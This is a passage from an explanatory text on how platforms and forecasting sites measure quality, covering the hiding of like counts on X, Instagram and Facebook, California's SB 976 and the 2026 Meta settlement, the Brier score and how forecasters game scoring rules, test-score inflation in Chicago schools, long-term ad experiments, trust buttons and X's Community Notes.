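The operators of the town site could take the like count off the page. Readers could then no longer follow one another's likes, but the software could still put the most-liked posts at the top. The benefit of hiding depends on what the site hides and from whom.

### What a site can hide

| What the site hides | What this blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The count, from readers | Herding on the number, and public standing from a high count | Authors learning from their own likes, and ranking by likes |
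| The count, from authors | Learning from the number, and coming to want a higher one | Feedback from replies, and ranking by likes |
| Who reacted | Liking a post, or not liking it, for the sake of appearances | Everything that depends on the total |
| The order of posts by likes | Promotion of well-liked posts, and guessing the count from a post's position | Herding and chasing likes, if the count is still visible |
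| The scoring formula | Gaming aimed at particular parts of the formula | Gaming by anyone who works it out, and selection by the score |
| Any of these, for a time | Early luck and early bought likes attracting more | All of the above, once the time is up |

In practice, a site that wants to hide a count from authors has to hide it from everyone, because an author can log out or ask a friend to look.

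A site can hide the ranking by sorting posts by date or at random. It could also show the ten most-liked posts in random order. Readers would lose little if luck is normally distributed, because the order within the top ten is then a poor guide to quality. An author who was sure of a place in the top ten would also have no reason to compete for first.

If a site hides engagement counts but keeps the ranking, much of the influence on readers remains. In the news experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, an article's position affected clicks about as much as its likes did.

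### Names without numbers

On 12 June 2024, X stopped letting users see who had liked other people's posts. Like counts are still visible, and people can still see who liked their own posts. If showing names deters people from liking posts that might embarrass them, the counts understate approval, and hiding the names should increase the number of likes.

Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, looked for those likes. They collected 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. Some accounts belonged to people whose posts users might not want to be seen liking, such as politicians, political influencers, alleged extremists and sex workers. The rest belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology commentators.

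Likes might have risen or fallen that summer anyway, so the researchers compared the two groups. If likes had risen by 10% on the risky accounts and 9% on the others, for example, only the extra 1% or so could be attributed to the change. They estimated a rise of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.3% to a rise of 4.4%. They then compared likes with reposts on the risky accounts, since X still showed who had reposted. Likes fell by 1% relative to reposts (interval from a fall of 2.5% to a rise of 0.5%).

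Chuai and colleagues conclude that the effect was null, meaning smaller than 1% in either direction. Their first interval is too wide to support that, since it includes a rise of 4%. The second makes a rise of more than half a percent unlikely, but only if the change had no effect on reposts. Left-leaning political influencers got about 13% more likes than the comparison group would suggest. But their likes didn't rise significantly relative to their reposts, so something else, such as that year's presidential campaign, probably explains the increase.

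The researchers also asked 203 American users of X how likely they would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if they were private. For abortion, the average rose from 35.5 to 40.3 when likes were private. Across six controversial topics, the rise was between 3 and 5 points. The averages for art and for charities that fight hunger did not change significantly.

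People said they would click "like" on slightly more posts about controversial topics in private than in public, and the average change was statistically significant for every such topic. Chuai and colleagues conclude that the individual changes were too small to matter for the group, because the margins of error around the public and private averages overlap. This seems to be a mistake, because the same people answered both questions, so the average of their individual changes is the change in the group's average.

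Survey respondents may not do what they say. Nearly half also learned of the change only from the survey, so they couldn't have responded to it before then. The study measured activity and intentions, so it can't show whether the posts people liked became more accurate or whether anyone felt better.

### Instagram's trials

Instagram tested hiding a post's like total from everyone except its author. Fortune (2019) reports that the test began in Canada in May 2019 and later spread to Ireland, Italy, Japan, Brazil, Australia and New Zealand. Hiding the total could reduce herding, but authors could still learn from the likes on their own posts.

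If visible likes attract more likes, hiding them should lower the total, and some industry figures fit this. In *Australian Like counts drop 15% following Instagram Like hiding test*, Giddings reports that Australian influencers got 10–15% fewer likes in September than in May, a much bigger change than in the UK. She concludes that hiding the counts was the main cause. But the two countries could have differed for many other reasons, and influencers may also have bought fewer likes once nobody else could see the total. The figures also measure only activity, so they don't show whether likes became a better or worse guide to a post's quality.

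Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021 that describe the company's tests under the name Project Daisy. Teenagers in the tests said likes mattered less to them, and they noticed good effects on themselves and others. But Facebook employees told Mark Zuckerberg in a 2020 slide that "we didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Screenagers quotes.

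These findings are compatible, because a teenager can worry less about her likes without becoming measurably happier overall, especially if likes were a small part of what troubled her. The evidence for a benefit is therefore specific to likes and self-reported.

Hiding the counts reduced Instagram's revenue by an estimated 1.0%, give or take 0.9 points. Facebook's estimated loss was 0.23%, give or take 2.29 points, so that test was too imprecise to distinguish no loss from one twice the size of Instagram's. Users also found it harder to pick out popular posts. One said he would normally scroll past a long meme, but might read it if it had a hundred thousand likes.

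Staff tentatively recommended launching the change on Instagram and dropping it on Facebook, where older users had cared little about likes. Instagram launched it in May 2021 as an option that users had to turn on. Platformer reports that the company, now Meta, has long maintained that the results were inconclusive. State attorneys general later alleged that the company had estimated the 1% loss of advertising revenue and then declined to hide counts by default.

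In 2012 the artist Ben Grosser released a browser extension that hides every number on Facebook, and he later made versions for Twitter and Instagram. In *Why Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, he writes that his own research "strongly contradicts Instagram's findings". He has listened to his users for a decade, but they chose to install a tool that removes counts, so they probably disliked counts more than most people do.

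Another of Haugen's documents describes 2019 research in which Facebook surveyed users in 18 countries about comparing themselves with others, and interviewed 46 people in India, Mexico and the United States. According to the Indian news site The Wire, most of the Indian interviewees firmly opposed removing like counts. The researchers suggested that Facebook could instead cap the reaction counts on other people's posts.

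The town site might cap its like counts by showing exact numbers up to 50 and "50+" after that. Readers could still tell a well-liked post from one that nobody had noticed, but an author would gain no public standing by going from 50 likes to 500. The cap would also hide differences among the highest counts, which are most likely to come from a footballer's fans. It wouldn't help with the front page if the software still used the full number.

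### Facebook's view counts

Meta has also been showing some numbers more prominently. In *Facebook tests view count display for posts*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in July that some Facebook users could see view counts displayed on their own posts. Only the post's creator can see the count. Meta confirmed the test to Social Media Today, which published the report. All creators who use Facebook's Professional Mode now have the feature, and Meta is testing it with a limited number of ordinary profiles.

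This display can't cause herding, because other readers don't see it, but it gives creators one more number to learn from and perhaps to want for its own sake. Hutchinson thinks views measure performance better than likes do, partly because people like fewer posts when they worry that others will find out. The X study gives that explanation little support. A view is also weaker evidence of approval than a like, as YouTube found when it ranked videos by clicks.

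### Hiding a score for a while

Some forums hide the scores of new comments for a time so that people will vote before they see how others have voted. On Reddit, for example, the moderators of a community can choose to do this.

Suppose one in twenty viewers, judging for themselves, would click "like" on a certain post. After 20 viewers, the post has one like on average, but it has a 36% chance of having none and a 26% chance of having two or more. Two equally good posts could easily show 0 and 2. After 500 viewers, the average is 25 likes, and the count has about a 97% chance of being between 15 and 35. If the site hides the count until then, the first number anyone sees depends much less on luck.

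The comment experiment by Muchnik and colleagues gives some reason to expect that delaying the display of vote counts would help, since early up-votes attracted more up-votes. But they tested the effect of an extra vote rather than a delay, and they measured votes, not accuracy. A delay would also help less if the effect of early luck tends to fade anyway, as van de Rijt argues.

Delaying the display of like counts works only if the site also stops sorting new posts by likes during the delay. Otherwise, a post that happens to get two likes moves up and more people see it. People can still buy likes during the delay, and those likes will be in the total when it appears.

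The right delay before showing a count depends on how long the post stays relevant. A one-day delay would effectively hide the count permanently on a post about tomorrow's road closure, but it would make almost no difference to readers of a forecast about the bridge in March.

### A California law and a court's objection

American lawmakers and courts have treated like counts mainly as a matter of young people's mental health. In 2024, California passed SB 976, a law on how online platforms treat minors. One provision barred platforms from showing a minor how many likes, shares or other reactions a post in a personalised feed had received, unless a parent agreed. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged the law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

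On 9 September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the like-count provision was probably unconstitutional. Writing for the court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) reasons that a like count is speech. Under the provision, a platform could show a minor a post, and could presumably tell her that other people had reacted to it, but not how many. The law was therefore a content-based restriction, because whether it applied depended on what the platform told her.

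Courts review such restrictions under *strict scrutiny*, which here required California to choose the least restrictive way of protecting minors' mental health. Nelson concludes that it hadn't, because it could have encouraged websites to offer voluntary filters for like counts, or taught children and parents about them. He relies on an earlier decision by the same court and doesn't discuss evidence of how well filters work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief in the case, notes that children, rather than their parents, would presumably control these filters.

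The court let stand a neighbouring provision that makes minors' accounts private by default, so that only people connected to them can see or interact with their posts. The provision applies whatever a post or reaction communicates, so it had to pass only a less strict test. Nelson accepts that it could protect minors' mental health, because a minor with a private account can't shape her habits to win the approval of a worldwide audience. The state may therefore limit how many people can add to a minor's count, but probably can't forbid a platform to display that count.

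This was a ruling on a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that NetChoice was likely to win on the like-count provision. It told the trial court to block enforcement of that provision in the meantime.

In August 2026 the trial judge, Davila (2026), issued a later ruling on the same law, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refusing requests from Meta, TikTok, Google and YouTube to block its restrictions on personalised feeds. According to the advertising trade site PPC Land (2026), Meta told the court that its models predict the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combine these predictions into a single ranking score. Davila held that ranking by such predictions conveys no message of its own, so the First Amendment doesn't protect it.

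If both rulings stand, California will find it easier to regulate how a platform uses likes internally than to stop it from displaying them. Davila's ruling may not stand, because it is preliminary and the companies have appealed. He refused to block the feed provisions during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

### The Meta settlement

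In August 2026, Meta agreed to hide like counts from minors as part of a settlement with US attorneys general, who had accused it of harming young users and misleading the public about the risks. Meta denies the allegations. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't obviously prevent this change, since Meta agreed to it.

Meta must by default hide like and reaction counts from teenagers on Instagram and Facebook, on their own posts and other people's. Only a supervising parent can change this (PPC Land, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) calls it "a ban", which leaves out the parent's power to lift it.

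Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment on 26 August 2026, and it took effect the next day. Meta has until late February 2027 to comply. PPC Land counts 51 states and other jurisdictions in the settlement, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* describes a deal with 29 states. The counts may differ because some states will get their own court judgments later. The terms don't apply in places that haven't settled, such as Florida and New Mexico.

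The term is also meant to protect mental health. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) lists visible like counts among the "social comparison features" that have been linked to poor mental health in young people. The term does not address accuracy, and a teenager who sees fewer numbers may be just as likely to believe a false post.

Still, the settlement covers more than Instagram's 2019 trials did, because teenagers will no longer see their own numbers either. That should weaken learning from likes and value capture, though a teenager can still count the comments under her photo. Meta must also let teenagers choose a feed that shows posts from accounts they follow in date order. Predicted likes will no longer determine what appears in the main feed of those who choose it.

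Katharina Kopp objects in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that the settlement leaves Meta's business of selling attention to advertisers untouched. She welcomes the removal of like counts but writes of Meta, "What it will not remove is the reason it built them." This is fair, since the like-count term changes what teenagers see but leaves Meta free to use their reactions in its ranking.

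### What readers lose

Hiding a count also takes away whatever readers could learn from it. Karen North, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, told Fortune that users look at likes and views to see what is popular. She thinks hiding likes may help individuals but takes away "the coming together of groups". In the sharing experiment by Epstein and colleagues, people shared a slightly better mix of true and false news when they could see counts.

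How much accuracy readers lose when counts are hidden depends on how informative the counts still are. When the operators first checked 200 posts, a reader who picked a well-liked post at random would have been right 70% of the time. If the operators had hidden the counts and the order, she would have had to pick from all 200 and would have been right 60% of the time. Once bought likes had made the count useless, hiding it would not have reduced her accuracy.

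In the harder case, where authors hurried to post first, the reader had a 50% chance of being right when she chose by likes. Hiding the counts would lower this to 40% if authors kept hurrying, but raise it to 60% if they went back to their old habits. She would be better off only if hiding the counts brought back more than half of the 40 accurate posts the site had lost.

Hiding like counts might not stop authors from hurrying to post if they can still see their own likes, because the earliest post would still earn the most. Operators would do better to find out why authors are hurrying before hiding the count. If the cause is a weekly prize for the most-liked post, they could end the prize and keep the count visible.

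### Who works out the formula

A site can also keep its scoring formula secret so that authors don't know what to game. But people can learn a lot from results alone. The political parties that complained about Facebook's 2018 change didn't need its table of points to notice that attacks on opponents did well.

When a site hides its ranking formula, some people can still learn more about it than others. An agency that publishes 100 posts a week can vary the length, picture and hour and see which posts the site promotes, while a resident who posts twice a month has too few posts to compare. Staff who know the formula may also talk about it, or leave to advise people who want to rank higher.

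Gaming damages a measure more when some people do it more than others. Suppose that without gaming, each post's ranking score would follow its quality exactly, and the scores would have a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that authors who know the formula can add 10 points to any post, and that they write no better or worse than the rest.

| Share of authors who know the formula | Correlation between score and quality |
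|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One in ten | 0.86 |
| Half | 0.71 |
| Nine in ten | 0.86 |
| All | 1.00 |

If everyone adds 10 points, the ranking is the same as if nobody does. Secrecy therefore works best if no author knows the formula, and publishing it is better than letting only half of them know. Publication wouldn't restore the correlation to 1, because real authors would still differ in skill, but it would remove one source of inequality.

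The example assumes that gaming doesn't harm the posts. If authors raise their scores through misleading headlines, publishing the formula could leave the ranking intact while making every post worse. But gaming a secret formula takes more effort, and in the model by Immorlica and colleagues, that added effort can itself lower the quality of what people read.

A site could publish what its ranking formula rewards but keep secret how it detects fake accounts, which honest authors don't need to know. Someone who buys likes could still test the defences by buying 50 and seeing whether they stay, but each test would cost money.

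### Checks by outsiders

Secrecy also protects operators from scrutiny. Goodhart's point about authorities that want to claim success applies to platforms too, because a platform that hides its scores can change them or ignore manipulation without anyone else noticing. Meta's emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election complicated a major experiment in this way.

Public numbers have helped outsiders find problems. Bubblemaps could question the Paris thermometer because it could see readings from other stations. Chuai and colleagues could study X's decision to hide the names of accounts that liked a post because X kept publishing the totals. But hiding the names makes fake likes harder to investigate, because outsiders can no longer check those accounts.

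Under the Meta settlement, an independent auditor will have access to staff, internal documents and raw data, except legally privileged material, and must publish a summary of each final report. PPC Land expected the first public summary to be more than a year away. The auditor will check whether Meta carries out the terms, so it doesn't have to report whether hiding the counts helped.

The town site is small enough for something simpler. Its operators could hide each post's likes for three months, then publish the full record. By then the numbers would influence few readers, and anyone could repeat the operators' check of 200 old posts. Authors might still chase likes, but they would have to wait three months to find out what had worked.

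## Grading against outcomes

The operators of the town site could also ignore reactions and grade each forecast by what happens. If an author says there is a 70% chance that the bridge will reopen by March, the operators wait to see whether it does, then give her a score that depends only on her forecast and the result. But this score can become a target too, so the operators need to know how authors can improve it without making their forecasts more useful.

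### The Brier score

The usual grade for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the bridge reopens in time and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose the author believes 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 100% to sound sure of herself, she scores 0 if she is right and 1 if she is wrong, so her expected score is 0.30. If she reports 50%, her expected score is 0.25.

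The same is true of any belief. If she believes *p* and reports *q*, her expected score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her report doesn't affect the last term, *p*(1 − *p*). The term before it is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A rule with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that there are infinitely many of them, but some rules that look just as sensible are not proper. If the operators used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, an author who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

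The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the part of her score that comes from her uncertainty, and she can reduce it only by finding out more. Suppose she calls the contractor, and the call has a two in three chance of raising her belief to 90% and a one in three chance of lowering it to 30%. Her expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.13. A reward for likes would give her little reason to call, because her readers can't tell whether she did.

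### Easy questions

An author can make only honest forecasts and still avoid the useful ones. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) work out which questions a forecaster should skip if she wants a low average Brier score. If her average so far is 0.09, she should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. An honest forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and any honest forecast between them has a higher one. A forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen her average whatever happens, since the best possible score for a forecast of 30% is 0.09.

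The bridge is therefore a bad question for her, and she would do better to forecast that the town hall will still be standing in March.

A common remedy is to adjust each forecaster's score by subtracting the average score of everyone else who answered the same question. Easy questions then earn her little, because everyone does well on them. But she still has some reason to choose which questions to answer. If the others all say 5% and she knows the answer is no, her forecast of 0% beats theirs by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters usually beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so correcting the crowd here would lower a good forecaster's average advantage.

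If the site adds up these differences instead of averaging them, copying becomes worthwhile. Suppose two members forecast 40% and 80%, and a third knows nothing and enters the average, 60%. If the bridge reopens, the first two score 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while the copier scores 0.16. If it stays shut, they average 0.40 and he scores 0.36. He beats their average by 0.04 either way. Lawsen and Sempere prove that the same holds for any number of forecasters, because squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones.

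One of the two authors was among the top 50 forecasters on the site Metaculus when they wrote. He thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast on every question. Copying also makes the crowd's average slow to change when news arrives, since people who copy rarely come back to update. This is herding again, but here the site rewards it. The operators could prevent it by hiding the crowd's forecast until a member has entered her own. This is easier to justify than hiding a like count, because she sees the crowd's forecast as soon as she has entered hers.

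Sempere and Lawsen suggest making everyone forecast on every question, or treating anyone who skips a question as having entered the crowd's median. Under the second rule, a member gains nothing by copying the median and can gain by correcting it when it's bad. She could still improve her relative score by using fake accounts to enter terrible forecasts on the questions she had answered.

### Keeping information back

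Relative scores also discourage people from explaining their forecasts. If a forecaster shares what she has learned, her rivals can use it and she loses her lead. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the ten leading Metaculus forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast, and five of them on 6% or fewer. The tenth had commented on 60%. They can't show that scoring made the nine comment so rarely, since writing comments also takes time. But one top-ten forecaster told them of commenting less after realising that it was better not to share, especially in tournaments with prize money. The organisers of one tournament with $50,000 in prizes eventually required at least three comments from each participant.

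People might even publish false information. In 2017 a little-known outfit called Delphi Analytica released a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70 by the end of the day. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought the poll's creators mainly wanted to fool the press, and Delphi Analytica denied trying to move the market. Still, anyone who knew about the poll in advance could have profited from it.

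For the town site, forecasters withholding information would be the more serious problem, because residents want to know why the bridge will open on a given date as well as when. The operators could score the forecasters as a group, so that each gains when another learns something. Sempere and Lawsen also propose a formula that rewards a forecaster for improving both her own score and the crowd's. It works only if the site pays her the amount the formula produces, so the operators would not know the total payment in advance. If the site instead used the formula to divide a fixed prize, helping a rival would again cost her money.

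### Disputes and delays

Someone also has to decide what happened. "By March" might mean before 1 March or before the end of the month, and on 20 March the council might open one lane to buses. A member who forecast 90% will score 0.01 if the operators count that as reopening and 0.81 if they don't, so she has good reason to argue. The operators can reduce these disputes by stating in advance what counts and who will judge it, but this encourages them to choose questions with a clear official answer. They might ask when the council will announce a reopening because that is easier to settle than when people can drive across.

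Delay also weakens the incentive to give honest probabilities. On the forecasting site CSET-Foretell, one leading forecaster commented on a question about whether the US government would sue any of three technology companies within four years. He wrote that a yes would earn him a lot of points, while a no would probably come years later, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then." This gave him a reason to overstate the chance of a yes even if the scoring rule was proper.

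Some platforms made this worse by mistake. In 2021 CSET-Foretell and Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mayor will resign over the flood, and that if he does, he will do it at the end of the next two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year. A member forecasts *r* for the two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the mayor resigns, those two weeks are the whole life of the question, and her score is (1 − *r*)². If he doesn't, they are only 2 of 52 weeks. Her expected score is:

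0.1 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *r*²

This is lowest when *r* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%, so she does best to report that even though she believes 10%. Sempere and Lawsen add that with a 1% chance of a yes on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is 99.86%. Their formula gives 88%, which is still far above 1%.

The fix is to give a question that closes after 2 of its 52 planned weeks only 2/52 of the usual weight. Her best report is then 10% again. The company behind Good Judgment Open told Sempere and Lawsen that it had already pointed out the flaw during an earlier US government tournament, where the other participants voted not to correct it. On one question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, Sempere and Lawsen found early forecasts that were high, which the flawed rule rewards. They don't think anyone did this on purpose. Forecasters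 may have learned to do it from their scores, much as Twitter users seem to have learned from likes to express outrage.

### Luck in a short run

Even with a fair rule and fixed questions, the better forecaster can lose. Suppose a series of independent events each has a true probability of 70%, and one author always says 70% while another always says 90%. The second author scores better by 0.08 when an event happens and worse by 0.32 when it doesn't, so he comes out ahead if more than 80% of the events happen.

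| Number of questions | Author who says 70% is ahead | Tied | Author who says 90% is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 10 | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| 100 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

After one question, the exaggerator is more likely than not to look like the better forecaster. The town may have only ten questions a year that residents care about, so reaching the bottom row would take about a decade. The operators could get there sooner by asking about every road closure and bus route, but they would then be measuring skill at forecasting things residents care less about.

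### Prizes for first place

The table also shows why a prize for the best score is a bad idea. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the event has an 80% chance and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Her expected Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.16 to about 0.18, while her chance of winning the prize quadruples. If the other forecaster expects her to do this, he will report more than 95%.

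Real contestants reason this way. The machine-learning site Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict American college basketball results. Its 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Exaggeration helps less when a tournament has more questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 other contestants, in which one player knew the true probabilities. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she answered honestly, 16.2% if she optimally distorted one answer, and 17.3% if she distorted two. In tournaments with more than about ten questions, distorting a single answer gained her much less. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful contestants were skilled forecasters who changed their answer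 on the question closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random.

No fixed method of picking a winner solves this completely. Witkowski and colleagues prove that under any such method, some false report will sometimes serve a forecaster as well as the truth. A lottery can solve it. In the version for two people, each starts with half of the tickets, and the site then moves tickets to whoever has the better Brier score. Her chance of winning is:

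½ + ½ × (his Brier score − her Brier score)

A forecaster can't affect her rival's score, so she maximises her chance of winning by minimising her own expected Brier score, which she does by reporting what she believes. For example, a forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

Those figures also show that the lottery hardly distinguishes a good forecaster from a bad one. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose running a lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change anyone's mind about another. The town site doesn't meet this condition, because another flood would delay both the bridge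 and the buses.

The operators could avoid the problem by paying every author a little according to her score, but organisers usually prefer one big prize because it attracts publicity and is simpler to pay. Even without a prize, an author may want to tell the local paper that she came first, and she can enter several contests and mention only the one she won. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, though the site might then have to pay more to make up for the lost prestige.

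Exaggeration isn't always harmful to readers. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a plain average of forecasts is more accurate when forecasters exaggerate than when they are honest, presumably because averaging tends to make a crowd's forecast too cautious. Better methods of combining forecasts can correct for that caution themselves, so they can work well with honest forecasts.

### A second measure that nobody is paid for

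If scores on the town site improve, the authors may know more, or they may have become better at choosing questions. The operators could find out which by comparing the scores with another measure of accuracy that authors have no reason to raise.

The economist Brian Jacob checked a school metric against outcomes in Chicago. In 1996 the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met national norms on a reading test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Staff at schools that didn't improve could lose their jobs. Pupils in three grades also had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. In 1997 about a fifth of third-graders had to repeat the year.

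*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) reports that scores rose sharply on the Iowa test, the city's own measure of the policy's success. The gains were well above Chicago's earlier trend and the gains in other large Midwestern cities, and they were largest at the weakest schools, which faced the most pressure. The same children also took an Illinois state test that did not affect promotion or probation, and their scores on that test showed no comparable jump.

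Jacob then looked at individual questions. In mathematics, pupils had improved most at calculation and number concepts, which the Iowa test emphasises, and little if at all at estimation, interpreting data and multi-step problems. In reading, they had improved about equally in every skill, but most on the questions at the end of the test, so they had probably become more willing to keep going. Cheating had also increased, but an earlier study by Jacob and Steven Levitt found that it could explain only a very small part of the gains.

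Schools responded in ways that test scores would not show, placing more pupils in special education, where many pupils' scores didn't count, and holding more pupils back in grades that the promotion rule didn't cover. Science and social studies scores rose more slowly than reading and mathematics scores. Jacob considers this strong support for Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of divided effort.

The gains may still have had value. Pupils did get better at arithmetic, and Jacob says any verdict on the policy depends on how much one values the skills the Iowa test measures. An unrewarded test can also understate what pupils know, because they may not bother to try. If the policy taught children to persevere only when a test mattered, that would not show up in the state test at all.

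Later evidence from other places is similar. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob compares states' own tests with a low-stakes national one and finds considerable score inflation in several states. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a review of 14 studies of state incentive programmes and two of the federal law that followed. The review did find a gain on the national test, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Rewarding test scores seems to have improved learning somewhat, but scores on the rewarded tests exaggerated the improvement.

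On the town site, the operators could check 200 randomly chosen old posts every year and publish only the overall share that was right. If that share were 60%, the true figure for the whole site would probably be within about 7 points of it. Authors couldn't choose which posts were checked, and nobody's standing would depend on the result. That protection would end if the operators began to praise or drop authors based on the sample, or if the council made the operators' grant depend on it.

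### Waiting for the long-run result

Businesses can grade by outcomes too, by waiting to see what a change does after people have got used to it. In an ordinary A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different users for a short time and keeps the version that does better. Hohnhold and O'Brien warn in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that the short-term effect doesn't always predict the effect after users have changed their behaviour in response.

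Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, worked on Google's search advertising. Google earns more at first if it shows more ads, but it has to fill the extra space with worse ones, and people who keep seeing bad ads learn to ignore ads in general. They call this "ads blindness" and the opposite, when good ads make people more willing to look, "sightedness". An experimenter can measure such learning by showing one group more ads for several months, then showing both groups the same ads and comparing how often they click. Any difference at that point must come from what the first group has learned, since the pages are now identical.

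The blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) reports that this work led Google to halve advertising on mobile devices, which reduced its earnings in the short term but increased them in the long term. A firm would have rejected the change if it had judged it by the first week's earnings.

How much a company gains by waiting for a better measure may depend on the product. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension, and hiding 82% of their ads raised the time they spent on Facebook by only 6%. This suggests that Facebook loses less by showing many ads than Google did, although time on a site isn't the same outcome as willingness to click. Google wanted revenue and waited for a better measure of it. A site that wants accurate posts would have to wait for a different measure, since neither time on a site nor willingness to click measures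 accuracy.

### Trust and distrust buttons

The operators can't grade posts about why the river flooded, and in January they can't yet grade forecasts for March. For such posts, they might ask readers for a more relevant reaction than a like. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) tested "trust" and "distrust" buttons in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*.

In the first experiment, 106 Americans saw 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true. On each post, they could press "like", "dislike", "trust" or "distrust", in any combination, or skip it.

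| Button | Share of posts that got it | Difference between true and false posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 19% | 6 points more often on true posts |
| Trust | 28% | 10 points more often on true posts |
| Dislike | 24% | 3 points more often on false posts |
| Distrust | 34% | 16 points more often on false posts |

The "distrust" button best separated true posts from false ones. People also used the new buttons more than the old ones, so a platform that adopted them might not lose engagement. But the differences between true and false posts are modest. About 33% of participants would have pressed "trust" on an average true post and about 23% on an average false one, so a platform would need responses from many readers to tell the two apart.

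The researchers then tested whether this feedback changes what people share. In the second experiment, 288 people chose which posts to share. Some saw counts of reactions that others had supposedly just made, though the counts came from the first experiment. People who saw trusts or distrusts shared true posts at a rate 18 percentage points higher than for false ones, compared with about 8 points for people who saw likes or dislikes, or no reactions. In a third experiment, with 391 people and posts that Republicans and Democrats had trusted to a similar degree, the gap was 10 points with trust and distrust counts, 4 with like and dislike counts, and 1 with none. Smaller repeats of all three experiments gave similar results.

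Beliefs changed less. At the end of the second experiment, participants rated how accurate each post was from 0 to 100. Their average error was 47 points with the new buttons and 51 with the old ones. Answering 50 every time would have given an error of 50. In the third experiment, the buttons did not significantly change beliefs.

The people who gave the feedback had nothing to gain by pressing one button rather than another. On a real site that promoted trusted posts, the councillor's friends would press "trust" on his forecast about the bridge whether they believed it or not, and vendors who sell likes could sell trusts too. The buttons also work only if readers know enough to judge a post, and most residents know too little to judge a forecast about the bridge. Trust counts are therefore probably a better measure than like counts at first, but about as easy to manipulate.

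### Notes that need agreement

In X's Community Notes, volunteers can add a short, sourced correction to a post that seems misleading, and other volunteers rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which makes it harder to get a note shown through the number of ratings alone. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems.

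Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the method. The software treats each rating, from 0 to 1, as a sum:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

It estimates these quantities from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. If a note appeals to only one side, the last term accounts for that support, and the note's helpfulness stays low. X normally publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40.

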